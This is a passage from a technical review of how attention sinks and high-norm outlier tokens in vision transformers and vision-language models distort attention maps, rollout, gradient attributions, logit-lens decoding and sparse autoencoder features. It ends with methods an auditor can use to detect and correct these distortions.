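$$z_j = c\, q \cdot k_j^{\perp} + c\,(k_j \cdot \hat{u})(q \cdot \hat{u})$$

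Here *c* is a constant, and *k<sub>j</sub>*<sup>⊥</sup> is the key minus its component along *û*. The second part depends on how far the key points along or against the text sink's direction. Most queries at the end of the prompt point along that direction, so a positive key component usually makes a patch brighter and a negative one usually makes it darker.

The team tested this in four models by enlarging the component in one token at a time. On average, attention to a token rose if its component was positive and fell if it was negative. Equally large changes in random directions produced a much smaller difference between tokens with positive and negative components.

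Editing only the sinks leaves the sink direction's influence on other tokens in place. With the query and the other keys fixed, changing a sink's key changes the softmax denominator, which cancels out when we compare two other tokens. If one patch was twice as bright as another within a head, it is still twice as bright after the edit. Part of that difference may come from the sink direction rather than from a better match between the patch and the question.

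Some of the remaining brightness also depends on position. After their key edit, Zhang and colleagues still found the most-attended token on the outermost row or column several times more often than expected by chance in the late layers of every model, and they did not correct for this. They found no such bias toward the border in the middle layers that they used for Qwen3-VL's crops.

Shrinking the sink-direction component in every key could clean the map further. Zhu and colleagues did this to improve answers, and average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose by 5.1 points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 2.7 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and less than one point in two other models. But because the component affects which answers the model gives, an auditor who shrinks it would get a map that explains the modified model and could misrepresent the one people use.

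## Gradient attributions, word decoding and learned features

Many explanations use more than the attention of a single layer. Some multiply the attention maps of all layers, some follow gradients from the answer back to the image, and others translate a token into words or learned features. High-norm tokens can distort all of these, but not always in the same direction. One method may greatly overstate the importance of a background patch that another gives almost no weight.

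### Attention rollout

[CLS] can get information about a patch indirectly, through a token that attended to the patch in an earlier layer. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout to trace such routes. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, write it as

$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(I + A^{(l)}\right)$$

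Here *A*<sup>(l)</sup> contains the attention weights of layer *l*, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix *I* represents the residual connection. Each row of *R* sums to one and gives each input token's share of the credit for one output token. The rollout map is the [CLS] row drawn over the image.

In these matrices, a sink is a column with a large entry in every row. The effect of multiplying such columns can be derived from the formula. Suppose that in every layer, the sink receives a weight of *a* from each other token and *b* from itself. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the sink's share of another token's credit after *k* matrices, then

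$$p_{k+1} = \frac{1+b}{2}\,p_k + \frac{a}{2}\,(1-p_k), \qquad p_0 = 0$$

and the share approaches *a*/(1 − *b* + *a*).

The result depends heavily on *b*, the sink's attention to itself. When *a* = 0.3 and *b* is also 0.3, the sink's share levels off at 30%, so multiplying the layers adds nothing. If *b* = 0.9, the share reaches 70% after 12 layers. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so *b* = 1 and any credit that reaches it stays there. After 32 layers, the depth of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model, its share would be 99.4%.

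Outliers in a vision encoder are different because they appear partway through the network. Rollout works backward from the last layer, so credit that reaches an outlier then passes through early layers where the same token was still ordinary. At each of those layers, the token keeps about half of its credit and the rest goes to the patches it attended to. In OpenCLIP's base model, the outliers appear after layer 6 of 12, so an outlier might keep only about a sixty-fourth of the credit it collected. The rest spreads over the image, which can make the map look cleaner without making it more accurate.

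Sinks also make the rollout maps of different tokens resemble each other. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient κ, which is half the largest total difference between two rows. They show that no row of *R* differs from the average row by more than 2κ in total. If every token gives the sink a weight of at least *a*, then κ is at most 1 − *a*/2 for one layer and (1 − *a*/2)<sup>L</sup> for the product of *L* layers. With *a* = 0.3 and 32 layers, the bound for the product is 0.006. The rollout maps for "knife" and "cup" would then be almost identical, even if the model processed the two words differently.

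Biccari and colleagues trained transformers to predict age from metabolic measurements and found that the rows became more alike with depth. They did not study images. They warn against treating rollout as a faithful attribution because it leaves out value vectors, normalisation and the feed-forward layers. Rollout therefore gives a sink full credit for the attention it receives, even when its value vector is near zero.

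*AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on a generative vision-language model and found large artifacts on the last two image patches, possibly because of the causal mask. The calculation above does not predict artifacts on those two patches, so causal masking may distort rollout in more than one way. Rollout located objects with an average precision of 43.6 and an average recall of 1.3. The AtMan method, which suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the change in the output, scored 65.5 and 13.7.

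### Relevance propagation

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) weights attention by its gradient before combining the layers. The method, often called CheferCAM after its first author, starts with *R* = *I* and updates it at each layer:

$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\left(\nabla A^{(l)} \odot A^{(l)}\right)^+\right], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{(l)} R$$

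∇*A* contains the derivative of the chosen output *y* with respect to each attention weight, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The plus sign sets negative entries to zero, and 𝔼<sub>h</sub> averages over heads.

Starting from the identity matrix credits each token entirely to itself, which is reasonable at the encoder's input. But an auditor who runs the method only inside LLaVA's language model starts by assuming that each image token represents its own patch.

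The gradient changes how the method treats sinks. A head's output is the sum of α<sub>ij</sub>*v<sub>j</sub>*, so

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j$$

where *g<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient of *y* with respect to the head's output at token *i*. If a sink's value vector is a twentieth of the normal length, this derivative is about a twentieth of the normal size, which offsets a large attention weight. Relevance propagation should therefore suppress sinks like those in Qwen3-VL, but not those in Gemma-4, whose value vectors have ordinary length.

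*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the attention weight and, for each patch, averages the positive derivatives over heads, attending tokens and layers. According to *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), LeGrad effectively filters out register-token artifacts. The equation above explains why this would work for sinks with short value vectors.

### Gradients through layer normalisation

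Gradients can also make a high-norm token look less important than it is. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, write the core of layer normalisation as

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathbb{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If we make a token ten times as long, the output stays practically the same. A small change of fixed size to the token now has only a tenth of its former effect, so the gradient is a tenth as large.

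Outliers in DINOv2-g have about 7.5 times the norm of other tokens. If the gradient arriving from later layers were the same for all tokens, the gradient at an outlier would be about 7.5 times smaller. A map of plain gradients would then show the outlier as unimportant even if the model relied on it. This is a derivation, and apparently nobody has measured the effect on outliers.

A common variant multiplies each entry's gradient by the entry itself. This cancels the factor of 7.5 but creates another problem. Ali and colleagues proved that the total relevance before normalisation equals

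$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i \mathcal{R}(y_i)$$

With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, only 0.001% of the relevance remains, because the positive and negative entries almost cancel. This happens to ordinary tokens too. A token can still have a substantial score because the residual connection bypasses the normalisation, but that score omits nearly everything the layer computed from the normalised token.

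Integrated gradients avoids this loss in principle. For an input *x*, a neutral baseline *x′* and an output *F*, the score of entry *i* is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + t(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*) if the integral is exact. In practice, programs estimate the integral from a limited number of points, and high-norm tokens make this harder.

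To see why, suppose the baseline is zero and a layer normalises the sum of two perpendicular vectors: the scaled token, of length *tn*, and a fixed vector of length *c*. The token's part of the result is

$$\frac{tn}{\sqrt{t^2n^2 + c^2}}$$

which rises steeply near *t* = 0 and then hardly changes. With 50 equally spaced points from *t* = 0.02 to 1, the estimate recovers 90% of the change when *n* = 10*c*, but only 23% when *n* = 100*c*. Moving each point to the middle of its step raises the latter to 80%. So the method can underrate a very long token simply because it takes too few steps.

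Ali and colleagues fix the loss in normalisation by treating the attention weights and the normalisation's denominator as constants when they compute gradients. *LibraGrad* (2024) describes a similar change. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) instead rescales the gradients to the same overall size in every layer. This multiplies every token's gradient in a layer by the same number, so it cannot correct an imbalance between high-norm and low-norm tokens in that layer.

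### How well integrated gradients finds the important tokens

Schaumlöffel and colleagues included integrated gradients in their ablation experiments, replacing the image tokens that had the largest attributions. The table gives the percentage points lost. The attributed and random sets contain 8% of the tokens in the LLaVA models and 16% in InternVL, roughly the size of the object sets.

| Model and task | Object tokens | Highest attributions | Random tokens |
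|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, classification | 38.7 | 14.2 | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-7B, localisation | 29.4 | 19.5 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-13B, classification | 33.9 | 16.1 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-13B, localisation | 39.6 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, classification | 50.1 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, localisation | 61.4 | 56.4 | 2.2 |

Integrated gradients clearly finds tokens that matter, but for classification it misses much of what the object tokens contribute. In LLaVA-7B, replacing the 48% of tokens with the highest attributions lowered the score by 25.9 points, less than replacing the 8% on the object did. Neo and colleagues found similar results in LLaVA-1.5, where they had to replace about 100 of the highest-ranked tokens to do as much damage as replacing 33 tokens on and around the object.

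These results alone do not show that high-norm tokens cause the errors. Such tokens make up about 1% of LLaVA-7B's image tokens, so even if all of them ranked in the top 8%, they would make up only about an eighth of that group. The method also did much better on localisation, even though the image tokens have the same norms in both tasks.

Another possible cause is that several of the object's tokens carry the same information. The gradient for any one token can be small if other tokens already support the answer, and removing the top-ranked tokens may leave some of the copies in place. Ranking by size also mixes tokens that support the answer with tokens that count against it. Testing the role of outliers would require reporting how many of the top-ranked tokens have high norms, then repeating the ranking without them.

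### Tests with and without registers

Comparing these attribution methods on the same encoder with and without registers would be a more direct test, because registers remove the outliers from the image patches. Apparently no published study has done this. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of methods on a single model. Bousselham and colleagues ran several methods on the base-size OpenCLIP model, which has outliers, and scored how well the resulting maps matched human-drawn outlines in ImageNet photographs and labelled points in OpenImages.

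| Method | ImageNet, mean IoU (%) | OpenImages, mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 40.6 | 8.8 |
| Raw attention | 43.8 | 0.9 |
| CheferCAM | 47.5 | 5.9 |
| LeGrad | 58.7 | 48.4 |

On ImageNet, the methods that give less weight to attention do better, as one would expect if short-valued sinks were the main problem. But on OpenImages, rollout beats CheferCAM. LeGrad also uses intermediate layers differently from the other methods, which could explain its lead. These scores measure the plausibility of the explanations rather than their faithfulness to the model.

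Rollout does not always mislead in tests of faithfulness. A deletion test covers image patches in order, from the highest score to the lowest, and tracks the model's confidence. A lower area under the confidence curve means the method found the important patches sooner. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports an area of 0.221 for rollout on a tiny vision transformer, 0.492 for Grad-CAM (a gradient method designed for convolutional networks) and 0.480 for a random order. But on MVTec, a set of photographs of industrial products, rollout did worse than RISE, which covers random parts of the image and tracks the output without using attention or gradients.

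*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) measures deletion areas for a vision-language model's correct answers on the MMStar benchmark. It finds 0.429 for rollout and 0.380 for AttnLRP, which has special rules for passing relevance through attention. Rollout is clearly worse here, but the test doesn't separate the effect of sinks from the effect of rollout's other simplifications.

Registers might not make rollout reliable either. Parodi and colleagues found that in a DINOv2 model trained with registers, [CLS] gives them about 20% of its attention by layer 6. Rollout reassigns this attention to the patches that the registers attended to in earlier layers, a step that a last-layer attention map leaves out. But since the model hardly needs the registers' specific content, rollout could correctly trace where that content came from and still highlight patches that did not affect the answer.

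### Decoding image tokens into words

The logit lens gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary, not only the most likely one. In the notation of Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, the probability of the word *v* for image token *s* at layer *l* is

$$p(v \mid h_l(s)) = \frac{\exp\left(U_v \cdot h_l(s)\right)}{\sum_w \exp\left(U_w \cdot h_l(s)\right)}$$

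where *U<sub>v</sub>* is the row of the output matrix for *v*. Computing this for "cat" at every patch gives a map of where the model supposedly represents a cat.

Word decoding often works for ordinary tokens in LLaVA-1.5. In 170 photographs with fairly large objects, Neo and colleagues found that an average of 23.7% of the object's tokens decoded to the correct class at the best layer, usually around layer 26. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also report that the maps often fail in Qwen2.5-VL.

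A token's norm can affect the map too. Language models usually normalise a token before multiplying it by the output matrix. If a program skips that step, making the token ten times as long makes every word's score ten times as large. Suppose there are only two candidate words, with scores of 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 73%, but at ten times the length the scores become 20 and 10, and its probability rises above 99.99%. The most likely word stays the same, but the prediction for a high-norm token would look far more certain than those for its neighbours.

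### The word "cat" on a patch of wall

Luo and colleagues decoded the encoder's high-norm tokens in LLaVA-7B, using 300 photographs of cats and 300 of people. They blocked attention to the image tokens inside the language model, so these tokens couldn't exchange information there. The high-norm tokens decoded mostly to words for the main object, "cat" or "person", and ordinary tokens decoded to these words much less often.

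The researchers did not break the words down by the tokens' locations in the image, but outliers usually lie on plain background, so many of these words probably came from patches that showed neither a cat nor a person. This fits the same team's probes, which recovered the object's identity from such tokens but little about its position. The word "cat" in such a token therefore seems to indicate that the image contains a cat, but not where it is.

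If a photograph shows a cat on a sofa and the token for a patch of bare wall behind it decodes to "cat", the encoder may have recognised the cat and stored that information in the wall patch's token. An auditor who takes the word as a description of the patch itself might instead conclude that the model mistook a shadow for a second cat, or that it cannot tell cat from wall.

Covering the patch of wall might not show which part of the image the word "cat" depends on, because the encoder could store the same information in another background token, where "cat" would then appear. A better test is to edit the cat out of the photograph and leave the wall unchanged. If "cat" disappears from the wall's token, the word depended on a different part of the image.

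A few such tokens can have a large effect on the map. If the cat covers 50 patches and 24% of them decode correctly, 12 patches on the cat are labelled "cat". Three high-norm tokens off the cat that also decode to "cat" would make up a fifth of all the patches with that label. If the cat covers only 12 patches, about three would decode correctly, and the same three high-norm tokens would make up half of the "cat" patches. This assumes that the 24% rate for large objects also holds for small ones.

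The word might also come from the language model, as the numbers in Neo and colleagues' photograph of apples apparently did. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that image tokens in the decoder share directions that reflect general statistics of language rather than the image. In photographs of dining tables without the objects usually found with them, such as cups, removing these directions cut false mentions of those objects by more than half on average. The team did not test high-norm tokens or word decoding, but if these directions affect the model's output, they could also affect which words an image token decodes to.

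In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) use the ranking of words instead of their probabilities. For each image token, they compute the share of competing words that rank below the target word, then train a classifier on these scores across layers. Multiplying a token by a positive number does not change the ranking, so this measure avoids the overconfidence described above.

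Location is still a problem for it, though, because its object classifier uses tokens outside the object's box as examples without the object. A high-norm token on the wall that decodes to "cat" would contradict that label. Even so, the full method separated correct from incorrect object-attribute combinations with an AUC of 0.95 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Veikherman and colleagues then applied the method to wrong answers, such as "green" for a red traffic light. They estimate that the image tokens contained the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Decoding the correct word from a token on the right object therefore doesn't prove that the model used that information.

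Esmaeilkhani and Latecki train the models further to make the maps more accurate. They reward a high probability of "cat" for tokens inside the cat's box and penalise it for tokens outside. This gave sharper maps and preserved the models' performance on questions about images. The penalty should also discourage high-norm background tokens from decoding to "cat", but those tokens might still carry the same information in a form that the logit lens can't detect.

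### Local and global features in CLIP

Researchers usually name a sparse autoencoder's features after the patches that activate them most. *Beyond Semantics* also examines how much of the image a feature depends on. It trains sparse autoencoders on the final layer of three CLIP encoders, including the 336-pixel ViT-L/14 used in LLaVA-1.5.

Their test relies on outliers moving easily. They cut two crops from the same image, one shifted by a single patch horizontally and vertically, so nearly all the patches appear in both with identical pixels. An ordinary token's features should stay with its patch, but the outliers often moved to different patches. Wróbel and colleagues average their attributions over small shifts and rotations, which should blur spots that move like this.

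The researchers measured the movement of a feature with the earth mover's distance (EMD), the least work needed to turn one map into another, counting both how much activation moves and how far. For feature *j*, the Contextual Dependency Score is

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{K D}\sum_{m=1}^{K} \mathrm{EMD}\left(M_{j,1}^{(m)}, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\right)$$

where the two *M* are the feature's activation maps in the shared area, each scaled to sum to one. *K* = 5 is the number of images, chosen because they activate the feature most, and *D* is the diagonal of the shared area. In the 336-pixel encoder, this diagonal is about 32.5 patches. One feature with a score of 0.017 moved by about half a patch on average, and another with a score of 0.322 moved by more than ten.

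Most features had low scores, but there were separate peaks at higher scores. The researchers placed a cutoff between the low scores and these peaks, at 0.13 for the 336-pixel encoder, and called the features below it local and those above it global. That gave 22,323 local and 10,445 global features. The table shows the average activation of each group.

| CLIP encoder | Global features, ordinary tokens | Global features, outliers | Local features, ordinary tokens | Local features, outliers |
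|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 1.7 | 83.5 | 31.5 | 10.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2.7 | 171.6 | 52.4 | 25.4 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 8.9 | 173.7 | 50.9 | 89.3 |

Global features are far more active on outliers than on ordinary tokens in all three encoders. The 336-pixel version is the only one whose local features are also more active on outliers, so not everything in its outliers is global. The researchers suggest that these outliers share local features with the plain background around them.

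To test what each group of features contributes, the researchers subtracted it from the tokens and trained linear probes on the remainder. Removing the local features from ViT-B/16 lowered its segmentation score on ADE20K from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the global features barely changed it (26.0). Fine spatial detail therefore depends mainly on the local features.

The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. Removing the global features raised accuracy slightly in every encoder, for instance from 80.7% to 82.1% in the 336-pixel version. In that encoder, removing the local features raised it more, to 82.9%. What remained was evidently enough to identify the class, but besides the global features it included whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, about 11.5% of the variance.

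A high score also does not prove that a feature describes the whole image. It shows only that the feature is not tied to its patch. Outliers share a large constant component, and a feature that represents only this component would move whenever the outliers did. It would score high while carrying no information about the image, so a further test is needed to find out what a feature represents.

### Why the most active patches can suggest the wrong meaning

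Suppose a global feature is active whenever an image contains an aircraft, and the encoder stores it in outliers. Aircraft often appear against the sky, so the outliers tend to lie on plain blue patches. A researcher who looks at the patches with the highest activations sees only sky and names the feature "sky". Another vision-language model captioning these patches would make the same mistake.

The name would then lead the researcher to wrongly expect the feature to be active in a photograph of an empty sky and inactive for an aircraft in a hangar. Looking at the whole images would show that all nine contain an aircraft, but if they all also contain sky, the researcher would still need to vary the aircraft and the sky separately.

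Even a feature that activates on an object can mislead in this way. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) used attribution methods to find which input patches caused a CLIP feature to activate. One feature seemed to represent an open mouth but also depended on the eyes and nose, so "roaring face" was a better description. Inserting the patches chosen by attribution into images controlled the features' activations better than inserting the patches where the features were most active. However, this approach depends on accurate attributions, and gradients can understate the influence of a high-norm token.

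In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) name a feature by its effect on the image rather than by the patches where it is active. They raise or lower its activation in the patch tokens, decode the tokens back into an image and look at what changed. If changing the aircraft feature's activation altered the aircraft, that would be evidence against naming the feature "sky". The method could still miss information that the decoder ignores.

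How the autoencoder is trained affects what it can learn from outliers. If the tokens keep their original lengths, the longest ones dominate the reconstruction error. For the same relative error, a token's contribution grows with the square of its length, so an outlier in DINOv2-g contributes about 57 times as much as an ordinary token. Outliers would then account for 58% of the total error, although they are only 2.37% of the tokens.

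*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) subtracts the average token and scales every token to a norm of one before training the autoencoder. This stops outliers from dominating training, but it also removes the differences in norm that identify them. A rescaled outlier is still mostly a constant component, so the autoencoder can reconstruct it well using a few features, even if it misses the small part that varies between images.

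A good overall reconstruction can hide this failure. *Beyond Semantics* reports a cosine similarity of 0.999 between the outliers of DINOv2-g and their reconstructions, or an angle of about 2.6 degrees. But outliers from different images are only about 5.5 degrees apart in that model. The reconstruction error could therefore be nearly half as large as the difference between two images' outliers, and the features might miss much of the information an outlier carries about its image.

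## How an auditor can detect and correct the distortion

When the brightest patch on an attention map lies on an empty wall, its token may hold information that the model used, or it may be a sink that hardly affects the answer. An auditor with access to the model's activations can usually tell which with a few measurements that take little compute. These measurements should come before any attempt to clean the map, because the right correction depends on the cause.

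### Plot the norms layer by layer

The auditor first runs a few hundred typical images through the encoder and plots a histogram of the patch tokens' norms after every layer. Outliers appear as a separate group to the right of the main peak, from some layer onwards. The auditor has to measure the norms before the final layer normalisation, which removes most of the difference between the outliers' norms and those of the other tokens.

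The norms of a model's output tokens alone can mislead an auditor. In DINOv2-L, Jiang and colleagues found that the maximum token norm falls in the last layer, so they identified the outliers one layer earlier. This may explain why Baxevanakis and colleagues saw a bright spot in that model's last-layer attention map that did not appear in the norm map. The last layer computes attention from its input tokens, while their norm map shows the norms of its output tokens.

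Published norm cutoffs don't transfer between encoders. Darcet and colleagues could use 150 for DINOv2-g because its ordinary tokens stay below 100. Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, and Luo and colleagues used 100 for LLaVA's encoder, where most tokens are below 60. A cutoff of 75 would misclassify DINOv2-g's ordinary tokens with norms between 75 and 100 as outliers, while a cutoff of 150 would miss any outlier between 100 and 150 in LLaVA's encoder. Norms in DeiT3-S run from about 900 to 1,400, so any of the three cutoffs would label every token an outlier.

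Rules based on standard deviations adapt to the model but have their own blind spots. If the norms follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of tokens lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. That is 13 of LLaVA's 576 image tokens, even if no separate group exists. A stricter rule can miss a real group, because outliers raise the standard deviation. Suppose a share *p* of the tokens has one high norm and all the others have the same low norm. The number of standard deviations between an outlier and the mean is then

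$$z = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

A rule that requires four standard deviations finds nothing once outliers make up more than 1/17, or about 6%, of the tokens.

Wang and colleagues detect outliers in DINOv2-g by direction instead of norm. They predict each layer's outlier direction *ν* from the weights and score every token *x<sub>t</sub>* by how closely it follows that direction:

$$l_t = \left|\frac{x_t}{\|x_t\|} \cdot \nu\right|$$

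They flag tokens whose score is more than four standard deviations from the mean, so the 6% limit applies here too. They worked mainly on DINOv2, so an auditor would have to check the predicted direction before using it on another encoder.

Norms are less informative inside the language model. Zhang and colleagues found that the norms of Gemma-4's sinks stay within a factor of two of the median at every depth. Pixtral's single sink has a massive activation, yet some tokens at the image border have longer vectors. A language model can therefore have strong visual sinks that don't form a separate group in a histogram of norms.

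### Change the question, then the image

A sink stays bright when the question changes, so an auditor can look for sinks by comparing the brightest patches in the same layers across different prompts. The auditor can ask about a different object in the same image, then use a generic prompt such as "Describe the image". When Zhang and colleagues replaced the V\* questions with a generic prompt, the sets of sinks in the late layers hardly changed. Of the tokens that appeared in either set, 73% to 92% appeared in both.

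This test is more reliable for showing that a patch responds to the question than for showing that it is an artifact. A patch that stays bright when the question changes isn't necessarily an artifact. If a dog fills half the photograph, attention may reasonably stay on the dog for most questions. But a patch that dims when the auditor asks about another object is responding to the question at least in part, and the auditor should leave it in the map.

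An auditor can test whether a spot depends on its position in the grid by mirroring the photograph. A spot caused by the content should move to the other side, while a spot like Pixtral's should stay where it is.

A blank image reveals other position-dependent artifacts. In *Denoising Vision Transformers*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave DINOv2 an all-zero input and got much the same noise pattern as with a photograph. The pattern also stayed in place across the frames of a video. They saw such artifacts in small and base models whose norms were not extreme, so a histogram of norms without outliers doesn't rule out artifacts. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) also uses input without content, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what kind of artifact to look for.

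### Compare image keys with the text sink's key

If a patch in the language model's map stays bright, the auditor should check whether its key points in the same direction as the text sink's key. Of the six measurements Zhang and colleagues made, only this one separated sinks from other tokens in every model with sinks.

The auditor first has to find the text sink by looking for the text position that receives the most attention from the question. In models built on Qwen3 and Mistral, it is the first token. In InternVL3-8B, which uses Qwen2.5, it is a line break in the system prompt, and in Gemma-4 it is the marker that opens a turn. If the auditor compares the image keys with the wrong text token, real sinks could look ordinary.

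An auditor also needs a plot to choose the similarity cutoff. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a cutoff of 0.5 selects about seven tokens per image, but 0.3 selects 84, most of them ordinary. In Pixtral, 0.5 selects about ten tokens around the one real sink, and only a cutoff above 0.8 isolates it.

An aligned key explains why a token attracts attention, but to judge whether the token matters, the auditor compares the length of the sinks' combined contribution with that of the full attention output. This ratio was either at most 16% or at least 100% in all ten models, so there is no tested cutoff for deciding when a sink is safe to remove.

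A model such as CLIP has no text sink in its image encoder, so the auditor can only compare token norms with the attention from [CLS] and then test the suspicious tokens by ablation.

### Choose a correction

Some corrections change only the picture, while others change the model or replace it.

| Correction | Access needed | Cost | Does it alter the model being explained? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
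| Blank the token in the picture | Attention map | Almost none | No | Misses weaker sinks and can hide the object |
| Fill it from its neighbours | Attention map and a list of sinks | Almost none | No | Invents a value and can smooth away a real bright spot |
| Weight attention by value length | Attention weights and value vectors | Little extra computation | No | Ignores direction, and keeps sinks with long values |
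| Test-time register | Encoder activations, with the ability to edit them | One search for register neurons, then one extra token | Yes, inside the encoder | Leaves sinks that form in the language model |
| Key edit | Language model's keys, with the ability to edit them | One extra pass per question | Only in the pass that makes the map | Does not clear Gemma-4's map, and can create a new sink in a small model |
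| Model trained with registers | A free choice of encoder | None if a version exists, otherwise full training | Yes, it replaces the model | Leaves sinks in the language model, and [CLS] may rely on registers that the map omits |
| Light fine-tuning (SINDER) | Encoder weights | About six hours on one graphics processor for DINOv2-g | Yes, permanently | Can ruin the features if too many parameters change |
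| Denoising the output | Encoder's output tokens | Training one transformer block | Not the encoder, but it changes the tokens that later parts receive | Can remove useful position information, and leaves the encoder's attention maps unchanged |

Blanking a token leaves a dark hole that a reader may take as evidence that the patch did not matter. Filling the patch with a weighted average of its neighbours avoids this. Wang and colleagues use such an average as a training target, and it could also fill patches in a map. Each token in the 3 by 3 neighbourhood gets a weight proportional to *e*<sup>−10*l*</sup>, where *l* is its alignment score as defined above, and the weights are then adjusted to favour closer tokens. Before that adjustment, a neighbour with an alignment of 0.9 gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of one with 0.1, so an adjacent outlier hardly affects the result. Nobody seems to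 have tested this averaging for cleaning attention maps. The filled brightness is a guess, so the auditor should mark the patch as filled.

The other choices depend on where the sink arises. If the encoder has outliers at the same positions as the bright spots, a test-time register is sensible to try first. If the encoder's tokens look ordinary and the keys in the language model align with the text sink's key, the key edit is more suitable. Zhang and colleagues did not test LLaVA-1.5, where the sinks that arise in the encoder spike in different dimensions from the text sink. The keys of those sinks may also point in a different direction from the text sink's key, in which case the key edit would miss them.

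An organisation that has not yet chosen an encoder can pick one trained with registers. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer design, includes four registers in every model. It attributes its cleaner maps to both the registers and its relative position embeddings, so the maps don't show the effect of registers alone. *DINOv3* provides more direct evidence, because four registers eliminated the high-norm patches in its 7-billion-parameter encoder, while a change to the attention mechanism left some. Such encoders are not always available. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues could find no public OpenCLIP model trained with registers.

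### Fine-tuning and denoising the encoder

The main risk of SINDER, the fine-tuning method of Wang and colleagues, is changing the model too much. When the team trained the singular values of the weight matrices together with the biases, DINOv2-g's nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet fell from 83.5% to 6.6%. Leaving the biases and the query and key matrices out of the training brought it back to 80.1%. Also limiting the training to ten layers at a time restored it to 83.5%.

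That last version also raised the segmentation score on ADE20K from 48.8 to 51.1. Depth estimation error fell from 0.370 to 0.337 with a linear layer applied to the tokens, but rose slightly, from 0.242 to 0.249, with a more elaborate decoder, perhaps because that decoder could already work around the defects.

SINDER may not remove every outlier. Training stops once more than 75% of the last 500 images have fewer than three defective tokens in every layer. Some images may still have several, so an auditor should repeat the norm plot on the repaired model.

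Yang and colleagues leave the encoder alone and clean its output. They assume that the output for an image *x* has three parts:

$$\mathrm{ViT}(x) \approx f(x) + g(E_{pos}) + h(x, E_{pos})$$

Here *f* depends on the content, *g* only on the position embeddings *E<sub>pos</sub>*, and *h* on both. To separate the parts, the researchers take many crops of one image, resizing and flipping some. A cat's features should move with the cat from crop to crop, while a position artifact stays at the same place in the grid. For each image, they fit small networks to the content and the artifact. They then train a single transformer block on 10,000 such results to predict the clean features directly.

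The denoiser raised the VOC 2012 segmentation score of DINOv2-base from 83.6 to 84.8. It also raised the score of the version trained with registers, where the researchers still saw weak artifacts, from 83.6 to 84.5. With the denoiser, DeiT-III's depth accuracy fell from 72.2% to 71.4%. The researchers did not test whether a language model trained on the original tokens gives the same answers with denoised ones.

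A denoiser can also remove information that the task needs. In DINOv2, denoising reduced a measure of how strongly the features depend on position from 0.44 to 0.22. *ElasticDino* (2026) warns that removing position information entirely severely weakens a model's ability to represent spatial relations. An auditor should be wary of denoised tokens when the question is which object is on the left. Users can switch the denoiser off, so the auditor can compare the model's answers with and without it.

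*Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* adds registers to an already trained encoder through self-distillation, in which a copy of the network learns from the original's outputs. This needs neither labels nor full retraining. As with SINDER, the result is a new encoder, so its maps explain the deployed system only if the organisation deploys that encoder.

### Check the corrected map

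A correction that runs inside the model should leave its answers unchanged, but accuracy is a poor test of this. After the key edit, InternVL3.5-2B's accuracy on HR-Bench 4K stayed at 76%, but only 87% of its answers matched the original model's. Gemma-4-12B's accuracy on HR-Bench 8K rose from 54% to 57%, with 77% of answers matching. The auditor should compare the edited model's answers with the original's one by one, along with the probabilities of the first answer token.

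The computation itself can also cause small differences. Zhang and colleagues reran two unedited models with a different implementation of attention, and the answer probabilities shifted about a tenth as much as they did after the key edit. An auditor can get a similar baseline by running the original model twice.

An auditor can use random controls to check whether the effect is specific to the sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text sink's direction from the sinks' keys cut their share of image attention from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction from the same keys left it at 66%. The auditor should also apply the correction to random ordinary tokens, because it may do harm there. In Pixtral, zeroing these tokens' component in the text sink's direction turned them into sinks, raising their share from zero to 56%.

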